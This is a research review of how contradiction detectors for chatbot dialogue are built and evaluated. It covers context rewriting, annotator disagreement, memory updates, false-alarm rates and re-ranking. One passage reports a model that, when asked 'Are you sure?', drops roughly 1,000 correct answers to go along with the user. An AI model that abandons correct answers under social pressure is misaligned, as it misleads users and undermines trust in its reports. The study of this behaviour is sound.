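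*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any $N \geq 3$ there is a contradictory set of $N(N-1)/2$ claims in which every pair is consistent. The proof uses the idea behind graph colouring. Suppose a clinic has two shifts, and Ann, Ben and Cara each work one. If Ann and Ben work different shifts, and so do Ben and Cara, then Ann and Cara must work the same shift. Adding the claim that Ann and Cara work different shifts makes the set contradictory, although any two of the three claims can be true together.

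Checking larger groups of statements doesn't fully solve the problem. He and colleagues describe a chain of yes-or-no values $z_1, \dots, z_{N+1}$ in which each claim says whether the next value is the same as the last ($x_i = 0$) or the opposite ($x_i = 1$). A final claim says that $z_{N+1}$ equals $z_1$. All the claims can be true only if the number of reversals is even:

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_N = 0$$

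Here $\oplus$ is addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$. If the number of reversals is odd, the whole set is contradictory, but removing any single claim makes the rest consistent. A detector therefore has to check all the claims together.

Even checking triples takes many comparisons. With 20 earlier utterances, checking a reply takes 20 comparisons for pairs and another 190 for triples. Instead, the method of He and colleagues has a language model judge the whole set. If the model finds a conflict, their program keeps splitting the set until it has isolated a minimal group of conflicting claims. With a perfect judge, finding a conflict among $k$ of $N$ claims takes on the order of $k \log N$ judgements.

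Such a judge now seems feasible for simple cases. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of spatial relations that could not all be true. GPT-4o recognised the inconsistency in 15% of them and o4-mini, a reasoning model, in 99%. Every set was inconsistent, though, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

How much these conflicts matter in conversation is less clear. Zheng and colleagues rarely saw a contradiction that involved several earlier turns, but their chatbots mostly made small talk. Conversations about schedules, budgets or travel plans probably produce more of them, because the statements constrain one another. People also disagree about which cases count. Gokul and colleagues give the example of a family that always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, skis every winter and takes only one vacation a year. These three statements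 contradict one another unless the family lives near a ski slope. Their two annotators recognised a conflict in only 17 of 40 such examples.

Gokul and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but flaws in the examples may partly explain it. One example in their paper has two identical descriptions of an artist, followed by a statement that he devotes all his time to a single pursuit. The third text can't make the first two contradict each other, because they are identical.

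### Arithmetic and world knowledge

In other cases, the two utterances contain all the information needed from the conversation, but the classifier has to infer that they conflict. One bot in the DECODE conversations says it has two daughters and later gives their ages as 4, 5 and 8. A CDCONV bot says it works two or three hours a day and then says it works from 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. RoBERTa detectors missed both contradictions.

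Missing knowledge can also cause false alarms. When a CDCONV bot said that it was Hui and later that it was Hui and from Yulin, the detector reported a contradiction. The Hui are an ethnic group in China and Yulin is a Chinese city, so both can be true of the same person.

The subtle self-contradictions that Tang and colleagues generate are difficult in another way. Their instructions give the example of changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors", which a classifier that looks for negation or opposite words would miss. A primary factor can also be one of several, so the phrases conflict only in how important they suggest the factor is.

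### Measuring the value of context

CDCONV provides a direct test of how much the missing context matters. Each of its 11,660 conversations has two turns, with a message from the user and a reply from a chatbot in each. People wrote the first message. A program produced the second, using methods that Zheng and colleagues expected to trigger contradictions:

- sending a short, uninformative message;
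- asking about something that the user or the bot had just said;
- rephrasing the first question by translating it into English and back;
- replacing a word in the first question with a synonym or antonym, or negating it.

The methods worked on both chatbots, EVA and PLATO. Short messages led to role confusion in 27% of PLATO's replies. Questions that began "Do you know" and asked about something the user had said led EVA to contradict the conversation 62% of the time. In some of these contradictions, the bot fails to recall what the user said. In one, a user mentions that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn and then asks when they bloom, and the bot says it doesn't know. The bot had said only that the flowers were beautiful and that autumn was its lucky season, so its two replies are compatible.

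Annotators marked 4,351 conversations as contradictory. In 70% of these the last reply conflicts with the history, in 18% the bot confuses the roles, and in 12% the reply conflicts with itself. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of detector. The first received only the bot's two replies, and the second received the whole conversation as a single text. The third used a separate classifier for each type of contradiction and gave it only the context that type requires. The classifier for role confusion, for example, did not receive the user's first message. The table gives the results for RoBERTa.

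| Measure | Bot's two replies | Whole conversation | One classifier per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two labels | 75.7% | 78.6% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy, four labels | 72.2% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| F1, conflict with history | 63.4 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| F1, role confusion | 46.5 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| F1, conflict within the reply | 29.1 | 28.8 | 33.0 |

The four labels are non-contradiction and the three types of contradiction. On the two-label task, separate classifiers correctly labelled about 110 more of the roughly 2,330 test conversations than the detector that received only the bot's replies. Part of the gain may come from using three trained models instead of one. Zheng and colleagues did not test this effect separately.

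Context helped mainly with conflicts between a reply and the history. Joining the whole conversation lowered F1 for role confusion by 3 to 10 points with all three encoders. The best score with any encoder was only 49.5 for role confusion and 33.0 for conflict within a reply. One likely reason for these low scores is that the training set has only about 460 examples of role confusion and 320 of conflict within a reply.

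### Rewriting each utterance to stand alone

Jin and colleagues instead kept the pair classifier and restored the missing context in its input. They used a second model to rewrite each of the bot's utterances so that a reader could understand it without the conversation. "Neither have I" becomes "I have never seen a Star Wars movie", which clearly conflicts with being a huge fan.

The rewriter is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one text and generates another. Its input is the earlier utterances followed by the one to rewrite, with a marker before each to identify the speaker. To train it, Jin and colleagues used the first six utterances of each of 10,000 conversations from two existing collections. The first two utterances served as context. Two annotators independently rewrote any of the other four that were incomplete, and a third chose the better version or revised it. This produced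 40,000 training examples.

In a sample from the human-bot conversations, 98% of the rewrites were correct and 93% were complete, but the mistakes can change who a statement is about. When a bot said that it had two daughters and "They're a handful!", the rewriter produced "Your daughters are a handful!", wrongly attributing the bot's children to the user. In another conversation, a bot that claimed to have a broken ankle said "I compete in rowing." The rewriter changed this to say that the bot was rowing when it broke its ankle. That helped the classifier detect a conflict with the bot's later claim of a four-wheeler accident, but the bot had not said how rowing was involved.

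Before testing the method, Jin and colleagues relabelled DECODE's human-bot conversations. About a third of the original non-contradictory ones contained only one utterance by the bot. The utterance-based method has no pair to compare in such a conversation, so nothing would lead it to report a contradiction, while the whole-history method can still report one wrongly. These easy cases, about 127 of the 764 conversations, may explain part of the utterance-based method's lead in the original experiments.

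The new test set has 453 contradictory replies and 1,436 others, and a balanced version has 453 of each. The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Joint accuracy is the share of replies for which the detector gets both the label and the conflicting utterances right.

| Input to the pair classifier | Area, balanced | Area, unbalanced | Joint accuracy, balanced | Joint accuracy, unbalanced |
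|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utterances | 89.0 | 75.4 | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| User's preceding utterance added | 88.1 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
| Rewritten by one model | 91.8 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| Rewritten by three models, scores averaged | 93.2 | 81.9 | 74.4 | 84.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise gains of 6.5 points in area on the unbalanced set and 4.5 points in joint accuracy on the balanced set, both of which require three rewriters. With one rewriter, the gains are 3.2 and 3.7 points.

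On the unbalanced set, at a threshold of 0.5, one rewriter helped the detector find about 10 more of the 453 contradictions, with almost no change in false alarms. Three rewriters helped it find only about five more, but false alarms fell from about 117 to 81. Averaging several scores often removes random errors, and Jin and colleagues did not try averaging three detectors without rewriting. The larger gain with three rewriters may therefore come as much from averaging as from the restored context.

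Of 95 contradictions that the detector missed, 28 had an incomplete last reply. The detector caught 18 of these 28 after the replies were rewritten by hand and 15 after automatic rewriting, so the automatic rewriter is already close to what a person can do. But even the manual rewrites recovered less than a fifth of the 95. The rewriter makes references explicit, and it doesn't count daughters or combine three statements.

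A poor rewriter can make detection much worse. A rewriter trained on questions from another dataset reduced the area under the curve on the balanced set to 73.9, and the detector found only 37% of the contradictions instead of 71%. Using an existing tool to replace only pronouns and similar references left the area almost unchanged at 89.1.

### More context, more shortcuts

Including the other speaker's words gives the classifier context it needs to interpret the chatbot's replies, but also more patterns that can predict the label without showing whether the chatbot contradicted itself. On DECODE, the whole-history method often reported a contradiction even after Nie and colleagues had removed the contradicted statement. CDCONV avoids the main cause of that failure because chatbots wrote both its contradictory and its consistent replies.

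In CDCONV, the trigger method used for the user's second message helps predict whether the conversation is contradictory. Only 26% of conversations with a short second message are contradictory, compared with 60% of those with a "Do you know" question about something the user said. Always choosing the more common label for each trigger method would be right 65.8% of the time, about 3 points more than always answering "non-contradiction". Joining the whole conversation improved RoBERTa's accuracy by about the same amount. Some of that gain could therefore come from recognising the trigger method, although the bot's replies may already partly reveal it. Testing the detectors with the contradicted reply removed would help show whether this is the case, but Zheng and colleagues did not do so.

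Experiments by Song and colleagues show that a classifier of whole sets can transfer badly. They tested RoBERTa on sets of sentences that follow logical templates, such as the one about the train, and measured the average F1 for the two labels. After training on such sets and on sets of questions and answers, it scored 0.97 when it received each set whole and 0.56 when it compared the sentences in pairs. A whole-set classifier trained only on the questions and answers scored 0.985 on new examples of the same kind but 0.47 on the logical sets, where always answering "inconsistent" would score 0.42.

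Rewriting limits this risk. The rewriter learns from people's rewrites, without the contradiction labels, so it can't learn that a certain kind of question usually precedes a contradiction, though it can misread the conversation. The pair classifier receives two ordinary sentences, much like those in its NLI training data. Adding the user's preceding utterance instead gave it the same words in an unfamiliar form, and its results got worse.

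General language models can take the conversation as input without any training on these labels. In *VISTA*, adding this context improved every model's F1 by at least 9.3 points.

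## When a yes-or-no label does not fit the case

People who have read a whole conversation often still disagree about whether two of the chatbot's statements conflict, partly because "contradiction" has both a strict and a wide meaning. Giving a detector more context can clarify what the chatbot meant, but it doesn't help in these cases.

### From impossible to unlikely

"I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" do not strictly contradict each other, because both can be true. Welleck and colleagues use a wider sense of contradiction that includes this pair, because the same persona is unlikely to say both.

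Read literally, this wider definition covers too much. Few people are lawyers who keep ferrets, so few personas would say both "I'm a lawyer" and "I have a ferret", but nobody would call that a contradiction. The definition makes more sense as a comparison. If $A$ and $B$ are the two statements, the strict sense requires

$$P(B \mid A) = 0$$

and the wide sense requires something like

$$P(B \mid A) \ll P(B)$$

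Being a lawyer makes it much less likely that someone is a doctor, but hardly changes the chance that they own a ferret. The formula doesn't specify how large the drop has to be to count as a contradiction, so each annotator has to decide.

Checks on Dialogue NLI suggest that people agree more readily on strict contradictions. At least two of three workers accepted the contradiction in 88% of the test cases made by changing a number, but in only about two thirds of those made by swapping an entity or a relation.

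Accurate statements can also count as contradictory under wider definitions. De Marneffe and colleagues count conflicting reports as contradictions. In one of their pairs, eyewitnesses said that a man jumped over the turnstile at a station, and leaked documents suggest that he walked in casually. Both sentences can be true, since each only describes what a source reported. This rule suits someone comparing news stories, but a chatbot that accurately summarised two conflicting hotel reviews would count as contradicting itself. Tang and colleagues count even a shift of emphasis as a contradiction.

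### How often people agree

Nie and colleagues had three people check each of about 6,300 contradictions that workers had written for DECODE. All three confirmed the contradiction in 65.28% of cases, two did in 19.18%, one in 7.87%, and none in 7.67%. The published table lists 6,214 unanimous cases, which doesn't fit these percentages. The correct number must be 4,121, which appears elsewhere in the paper and fits exactly.

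In about a third of cases, at least one reader failed to see a contradiction that someone had written on purpose. Nie and colleagues left all of these cases out of the development and test sets. This makes the test labels reliable, but the detector's 93% accuracy applies only to contradictions that none of the checkers disputed. It also weakens their argument that people are far better than detectors at this task. They point out that at least three people verified every test example, but they had excluded any example that one of those people disputed.

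People agree much less about contradictions in chatbot replies than in human-written ones. Sato and colleagues looked at replies in which at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, and calculated how often the other two agreed. They report 78.4% for DECODE's human-written replies and 30.4% for their own collection of chatbot replies. The 78.4% appears to be based on the misprinted count of 6,214. Using 4,121 instead gives 70.7%, still more than twice the chatbot figure. The table shows how the votes divide. In the chatbot column, the shares for one and two votes are estimated from the size of the collection.

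| Workers who saw a contradiction | Replies written by people | Replies by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 8.5% | about 40% |
| Two of three | 20.8% | about 30% |
| All three | 70.7% | 30.4% |

Sato and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to write ambiguously. In one example, a speaker mentions having had a promising interview that day. When asked how it went, a chatbot answering as that speaker says it probably went well, "because they called me back to set up an interview." The reply is consistent if this is a second interview, but it contradicts the earlier statement if it is the same one, since the speaker can't have had it yet.

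Choosing the replies with a DECODE detector probably also lowered agreement by favouring borderline cases, whereas DECODE's writers were trying to produce contradictions that others would recognise. Sato and colleagues' workers scored between 0.41 and 0.47 on the scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption workers scored 0.77 for contradiction on the same scale.

With only two labels, researchers have to decide how many votes make a reply contradictory. Only about half of the replies that Sato and colleagues labelled contradictory had all three votes, and the rest had two. A detector trained on these replies receives the same label for both groups.

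Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority to label a reply contradictory can halve a chatbot's measured error rate. Nie and colleagues had three people judge 76 replies by BlenderBot, in conversations where people had already caught it contradicting itself. By majority vote, 84.2% of the replies were contradictory, but only 42.1% were when all three judges had to agree.

Nie and colleagues also compared their detectors with these judgements. They grouped chatbot utterances by how many annotators had called them contradictory and measured the fire rate, the share of each group that a detector flags.

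| Annotators who saw a contradiction | Utterance-based, trained on DECODE | Utterance-based, trained on DNLI | Whole-history, trained on DECODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 44.3% | 44.8% | 31.7% |
| Two | 46.3% | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Three | 74.3% | 65.1% | 50.1% |

The utterance-based detector trained on DECODE flags only 5.5% of what people say in these conversations, so even a single annotator's vote for a contradiction is a sign that something may be wrong. But the detector flags utterances with one vote almost as often as those with two, although a majority rule would count only the latter as contradictions. The rate rises sharply only when all three annotators agree, so a detector like this is better at finding obvious contradictions than at settling disputed ones.

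### Changes that are not faults

Even when everyone agrees that two statements conflict, the later one may be an improvement. People often correct themselves and each other in conversation, which linguists call repair. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how five language models respond to repair. They gave the models 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that do not, then questioned each reply, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

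GPT-4o, a model from 2024, kept its answer in 72% to 77% of the cases where it was wrong. A contradiction detector would flag none of these cases, because repeating a mistake is consistent. It would report a contradiction when GPT-4o corrected itself.

An open model from DeepSeek changed its answers far more often. On problems with an answer, 95% of its first answers were right. After "Are you sure?", it abandoned about 1,000 right answers and corrected only about 80 wrong ones. On problems without an answer, where the right response is to say so, it made many more mistakes at first, but the same question led it to correct roughly 1,000 of them and abandon only about 50 right responses. A detector that compared only the first and second answers would treat the corrections and the new mistakes alike.

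Some systems retract their own words by design. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a very small model starts the reply and a larger one in the cloud continues it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default writes "Correction:" followed by a sentence that fixes the error. In another mode, it uses a joke to return to the right answer.

A detector that ignores conflicts after a phrase such as "Correction:" or "Actually" would miss the joking version and could excuse changes that correct nothing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself, argues that a model's "Wait, that's not right" is a real correction only when it is based on something concrete, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact, and may otherwise be only a habit of style.

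Facts also change during a conversation, or between one conversation and the next. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from real texts and concluded that they arose mainly from new information, such as a rising death toll, and from people seeing an event differently. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) gives the example of a user who hasn't yet had a COVID test and later reports a positive result. The sentences conflict, and the chatbot should replace the old one in its memory.

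*Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) turns this into a set of labels for updating a chatbot's memory. A new sentence replaces an old one if it contradicts or implies it, and the system keeps both if they are neutral. Because the aim is to keep the memory current, the system groups contradiction with entailment, whereas the two-label detector separates them.

In role-play, a reply can be wrong because it is consistent with earlier ones. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of how AI companions use what they remember, describes a user whose story had moved on by about two years. The user's character now had better grades, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. A pair classifier would score this mistake as more consistent than a reply that kept up with the plot. It would also have trouble with a chatbot that plays a pirate at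 the user's request and later, speaking as itself, says it has never been to sea. The utterance-based method does not take the user's request as input, and for the same reason it would treat a joke as a literal claim if only the user's words showed that the chatbot was joking.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chatbots' long-term memory, separates three kinds of conflict between a user's statements. The examples in the table are invented.

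| Kind of conflict | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: a true update | "I live in Leeds", then "I've moved to York" | Use the later statement |
| Static: a false contradiction of a stable fact | "I was born in May", then "My birthday is in June" | Keep the earlier statement |
| Conditional: both hold in different conditions | "I drink coffee at work", "I only drink tea at home" | Choose by situation |

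A two-label detector can't distinguish a true update from a false contradiction, since both are conflicts. The wording often doesn't show which one a conflict is. Tao and colleagues know because they generate the conversations from profiles they wrote, but a developer with only a transcript has no such profile to check. Of the ten earlier memory benchmarks they compare, nine cover only true updates and one covers no conflicts.

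### Finer scores and more labels

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no label with a score for the degree of conflict. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for dialogue agents, uses such a score to determine whether to revise its stored description of a user. In one example, a user who has often spoken enthusiastically about social gatherings skips an invitation and spends the time alone. The user might be busy at work, so the score is above zero but well below its maximum, and the system still describes the user as sociable. This approach suits evidence that builds up over several events.

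A contradiction classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, but yes-or-no training labels don't define what a middling score means. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of readers would see a contradiction, or that the classifier is uncertain about a case that any reader would find obvious.

Labels that record how annotators voted would give the score a clearer meaning. If $q$ is the share of annotators who saw a contradiction and $p_C$ is the classifier's probability of one, the cross-entropy penalty becomes

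$$L = -q \ln p_C - (1 - q) \ln (1 - p_C)$$

The loss is smallest when the contradiction score $p_C$ equals $q$, the fraction of votes for contradiction, so training pushes the score for a reply with one vote out of three towards one third. Nie and colleagues used such fractions to report results, but not to train their detectors. By this measure, the 76 BlenderBot replies were 75.0% contradictory. The roughly 7,000 replies that Sato and colleagues excluded for having a single vote would be natural training examples.

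Three votes give only a rough estimate, though. If half of all readers would see a contradiction, three readers chosen at random will be unanimous, one way or the other, a quarter of the time. The fraction also doesn't show why readers disagree. They may disagree about the interview because the word is ambiguous, and about the lawyer who is also a doctor because they apply different standards.

Additional labels can supply some of that information. *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (2021), a benchmark for assistants that help with tasks, gives each reply three yes-or-no labels for whether it contradicts the earlier conversation, the user's current request, and the database the assistant uses. These labels are more informative together than separately. For example, a navigation assistant might first say a route is clear and then report a road block. If the database also shows the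 road block, the second reply is probably a correction. A reply that agrees with the conversation but contradicts the database repeats an earlier mistake. This method works only when there is a record to check against, and there is none for most of what a chatbot says about itself in small talk.

For conflicts in what users say, Wang and colleagues use an extra label for explicit revision, which separates open changes of mind from implicit conflicts. In their benchmark, 127 of the 300 conversations contain an implicit conflict. GPT-5.5 found 11% of the implicit conflicts and Claude Opus 4.8 found 43%, while their small trained model found 84%. The general models often mistook an implicit conflict for normal dialogue.

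Two annotators reached an agreement of 0.87 on the three labels, far higher than for chatbot replies. But they were labelling real conversations, most of which were normal, and they couldn't reliably identify a single implicit conflict. The 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that people agree on implicit conflicts. Annotators then wrote the conflicts for the benchmark themselves.

The revision label also suits users better than chatbots. Users decide what they want, so when a user openly states a change, the new preference replaces the old one. A chatbot that has called itself a lawyer and then says "Actually, I'm a doctor" has also stated the change openly, but it has given no reason to believe the new claim.

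### Asking which statement holds

Another remedy is to ask the speaker. Zhang, Jin and colleagues built a dataset of 27,180 Chinese conversations for this purpose in *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (2024). Annotators added to each conversation an utterance that conflicted with something the same speaker had said, and explained the conflict. They also wrote a question the other speaker could ask to clear it up. If someone says they went to the supermarket yesterday and then claims to have stayed at home for four days, the question is "So were you home yesterday or did you go to the supermarket?"

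Asking a question like this avoids assuming that anyone is at fault. The answer could reveal a correction, a joke or a misunderstanding, so the detector doesn't have to identify these itself. Zhang and colleagues intend such questions mainly for users' statements, because a developer can check a chatbot's own reply before the user sees it.

In a manual check of 100 questions that each model wrote about a pair of conflicting utterances, a 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded in 92 cases and BART, a much smaller model trained on the dataset, in 56. On another 100 questions about conflicts within a whole conversation, GPT-4 succeeded in 79 cases and BART in 36. In one of BART's failures, a user wanted coffee because they were sleepy and then suggested Chinese tea. BART asked whether the user was really sleepy, although the apparent conflict was about the drink.

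When BART also received the annotators' explanation of the conflict, its successes rose to 91 and 82. A label that only marks a contradiction therefore leaves out much of what a model needs to ask a good question. The utterance-based method could supply part of this by listing the conflicting utterances, but it would not explain why they conflict.

All of these tests started from a known conflict, whereas a deployed system would first have to find it. When GPT-4 had to decide whether an utterance fitted the preceding conversation, it found 82% of the inconsistencies but also flagged about 37% of the consistent utterances. If its success at asking questions is independent of its success at detection, it would find and successfully query about 65% of the inconsistencies. It would also question users unnecessarily about the consistent utterances it had flagged.

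## Using the score in conversation: false alarms, metrics and re-ranking

Most of the tests described so far contain as many contradictions as consistent replies. In real conversations contradictions are less common, so Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every bot utterance in the raw logs behind the human-bot test, which contain 764 conversations and 381 contradictory replies. The best detector, the utterance-based one trained on DECODE, caught 74.28% of the contradictions, but only 23.94% of the replies it flagged were contradictions. Of the roughly 1,182 replies it flagged, 283 were contradictions and about 899 were false alarms, an average of more than one false alarm per conversation.

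| Detector | Caught, of 381 | False alarms | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance-based, DECODE | 283 | 899 | 23.9% | 87.2 |
| Utterance-based, ANLI third round | 159 | 547 | 22.5% | 76.4 |
| Utterance-based, DNLI | 248 | 1,272 | 16.3% | 79.3 |
| Whole-history, DECODE | 191 | 929 | 17.1% | 73.4 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen contradictory reply scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random guessing gives 50%. AUC does not depend on the proportion of contradictory replies, so a detector can have a good AUC but poor precision.

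### Why balanced accuracy was misleading

On the balanced human-bot test, the same detector was right 84.69% of the time (647 of 764 conversations). The contradictory half of that test contains practically the same replies as the raw logs, so the detector should have caught about 284 of the 382. It must then have classified about 363 of the 382 consistent replies correctly and raised about 19 false alarms, for a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a precision of about 94%.

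The false-alarm rate on the raw logs depends on the number of bot replies, which is not stated. Nie and colleagues calculate that a detector which never reported a contradiction would be right 95.73% of the time, but they base this on a total of 8,933 utterances, which seems to include the users' turns. The detector flagged 1,182 bot utterances, or 22.9% of them, so the bots produced about 5,160. The figures for two other detectors give almost the same number. This estimate is rough, because 5,160 is more than half of 8,933, which is odd if the speakers took strict turns. With 5,160 bot utterances, 7.4% are contradictory and the false-alarm rate is 19%. If the bots produced exactly half of the utterances, the figures are 8.5% and 22%.

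So two things changed between the tests. Contradictions became rarer, and the detector made mistakes on a larger share of the consistent replies. Bayes' rule separates the two effects. Let $\pi$ be the share of replies that are contradictory, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

With $r$ at 74.3% and $f$ still at 5%, lowering $\pi$ from 50% to 7.4% reduces precision from 94% to 54%. The rest of the fall, from 54% to 24%, comes from the higher false-alarm rate. The consistent replies in the balanced test were evidently easier than average. About a third come from the conversations Jin and colleagues noticed, which have only one bot utterance, but leaving these out raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 7%, so the replies must have been easier for other reasons too.

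Some of the 899 false alarms may also be real contradictions. The detector's recall on the logs equals the rate at which it flags replies that all three annotators called contradictory, so the 381 contradictions counted in the logs seem to be the unanimous cases. A flagged reply that only one or two annotators called contradictory would then count as a false alarm. In a sample of 76 BlenderBot replies, 32 were called contradictory by all three annotators and 43 by one or two. If all the bots had this mix, roughly 230 of the false alarms would be replies that at least one annotator called contradictory, and counting those as correct would raise precision to about 44%.

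### How rarity and the threshold set precision

The next table applies the formula to other conditions, keeping recall at 74.3%. One contradictory reply in 30 is roughly the rate Zheng and colleagues found in the conversations they read.

| Contradictory replies | Precision if 19% of consistent replies are flagged | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 7.4% | 24% | 54% | 86% |
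| 1 in 30 | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 13% | 43% |

The same detector therefore has lower precision on a chatbot that contradicts itself less often. If a developer halves the number of contradictions, nearly all the false alarms remain, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces recall, which the table keeps fixed. Nie and colleagues report precision only for a threshold of 0.5, but a rough model can estimate the results at other thresholds. Suppose that the scores, suitably rescaled, form two bell curves of equal width, one for contradictory and one for consistent replies, far enough apart to give an AUC of 87.16. At a false-alarm rate of 19%, this model predicts a recall of 76%, close to the real 74%. It also predicts that no threshold gives both high precision and high recall on these logs. A threshold strict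 enough to flag only 5% of consistent replies would catch about 48% of the contradictions, with a precision of 44%. One that flags only 1% would catch about 24%, with a precision of 65%.

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Someone searching the logs for contradictions would find one in every four flagged replies, compared with one in every 14 replies read at random, so they would have far fewer replies to read for each contradiction found. But a system that interrupted the user at every flag would be wrong three times out of four. Nie and colleagues suggest strictly blocking a chatbot's inconsistent replies, where a false alarm does little harm as long as the chatbot has another good reply to offer.

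A system can also remove some false alarms before scoring. In an example from Shil and Samui, a user asks for a new slogan, and their system takes the old slogan out of the comparison so that the new one doesn't count as a contradiction. The utterance-based method can't do this because its input doesn't include the user's request.

### Averages over many replies

The detector's score can be useful when averaged over hundreds of replies, even if it is unreliable for a single reply. Nie and colleagues computed the mean score for each type of bot in their logs, using only bots with at least 180 utterances, and compared it with the share of replies that people had judged contradictory. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

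The formula for the share of replies that a detector flags shows why averaging helps:

$$\text{share flagged} = f + (r - f)\pi$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for every bot, the share of replies flagged rises linearly with the true contradiction rate $\pi$, from the same baseline of false alarms. Given enough replies, the detector would then rank the bots correctly even with a precision of 24%.

In practice $f$ probably differs between bots. The human-judged rates in the comparison run from about 4% to 12%, so even a perfect detector's mean scores would spread over only about 8 points. The actual scores are plotted on an axis from 0.15 to 0.5, so much of the difference must come from how the detector scores the bots' consistent replies. Bots that contradict themselves more may also write more vaguely or return more often to the same subjects, which would raise their scores and still leave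 a strong correlation with the human-judged rates. If so, a developer could lower a bot's mean score by changing its style, without removing any contradictions.

The average is also a poor estimate of the contradiction rate. The detector flagged 22.9% of bot utterances, but only about 7.4% were contradictory. Solving the formula for $\pi$ corrects for this, but the result is very sensitive to $f$. Lowering $f$ from 18.8% to 17% raises the estimate from 7.4% to over 10%. The metric is therefore better for comparing similar versions of one chatbot than for reporting how often it contradicts itself.

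More recent metrics of this kind do not always merge entailment and neutral. *D-SMART* (2025), a memory and reasoning system for dialogue, scores each turn against the history with a three-label NLI model:

$$CS = \frac{(P_E - P_C) + 1}{2}$$

Here $P_E$ and $P_C$ are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. A reply that repeats an earlier statement scores close to 1, and a contradiction scores close to 0. A reply that adds something new, with $P_E$ at 0.05 and $P_C$ at 0.02, scores only 0.515, although a two-label detector would give it a 98% chance of being free of contradiction. This metric therefore gives higher scores to a chatbot that repeats itself.

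### Choosing among candidate replies

Re-ranking uses the score before the user sees anything. The chatbot produces several candidate replies, and the detector's score helps to choose among them. Welleck and colleagues tested this with a dialogue model that selects its reply from a list of existing utterances and gives each candidate $u_i$ a score $s_i$. Their NLI model compares the candidate with every sentence of the persona. If it predicts no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score $s_i^{\text{contradict}}$ is 0. Otherwise, the score is the highest probability among the predicted contradictions. The new ranking uses

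$$s_i^{\text{re-rank}} = s_i - \lambda (s_1 - s_k)\, s_i^{\text{contradict}}$$

where $s_1$ is the best original score, $s_k$ is the $k$-th best and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference $s_1 - s_k$ adapts the penalty to whatever scale the dialogue model uses. Suppose that the best candidate scores 5.0, the second 4.6 and the tenth 3.0, with $k = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the values that Welleck and colleagues used. If the best candidate has a contradiction score of 0.9, its new score is $5.0 - 2.0 \times 0.9 = 3.2$, and the second candidate takes first place unless it also contradicts the persona. A contradiction score of 1 would lower the best candidate exactly to the tenth candidate's original score.

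The test sets were designed to elicit contradictions from the model. Each list had 31 candidates: the real next utterance, ten that agreed with a persona sentence, ten that contradicted one, and ten chosen at random. One set covered possessions and relatives, another covered likes, and the third covered personal attributes.

| Test set | Top choice contradicts persona, before | After | Top choice is the real utterance, before | After |
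|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haves | 32.5% | 8.96% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

Re-ranking removed almost three quarters of the contradictions on the first set. It also made the model choose the real utterance more often, so the gain in consistency did not come from choosing irrelevant replies. But the labels for these candidates and for the NLI model's training data came from the same kind of fact triples, so the test favours the detector.

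Welleck and colleagues also had people talk to the model, in 100 conversations with re-ranking and 100 without, and mark each reply that contradicted the persona or an earlier utterance. Adjusted for how strict each person was, the share of replies marked fell from 0.25 without re-ranking to 0.16 with it, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06. The unadjusted share fell from 0.23 to 0.19. Both drops agree in direction with the automatic tests, but the adjusted drop is about as large as its uncertainty.

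### The detector as selector and judge

Nie and colleagues applied re-ranking to a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, which writes its replies instead of selecting them. They returned to 76 points in the logs where people had caught the bot contradicting itself and generated new replies in several ways. Beam search builds the most probable replies in parallel and keeps the best ten. Top-k sampling draws each token at random from the 40 most probable. Sample-and-rank draws 20 replies and keeps the most probable one. The detector then assessed the results, as did human judges by majority vote.

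| Method | Contradictory according to the detector | Contradictory according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 84.2% |
| Top-k sampling | 42.1% | 69.7% |
| Sample-and-rank | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 2.6% | 39.5% |

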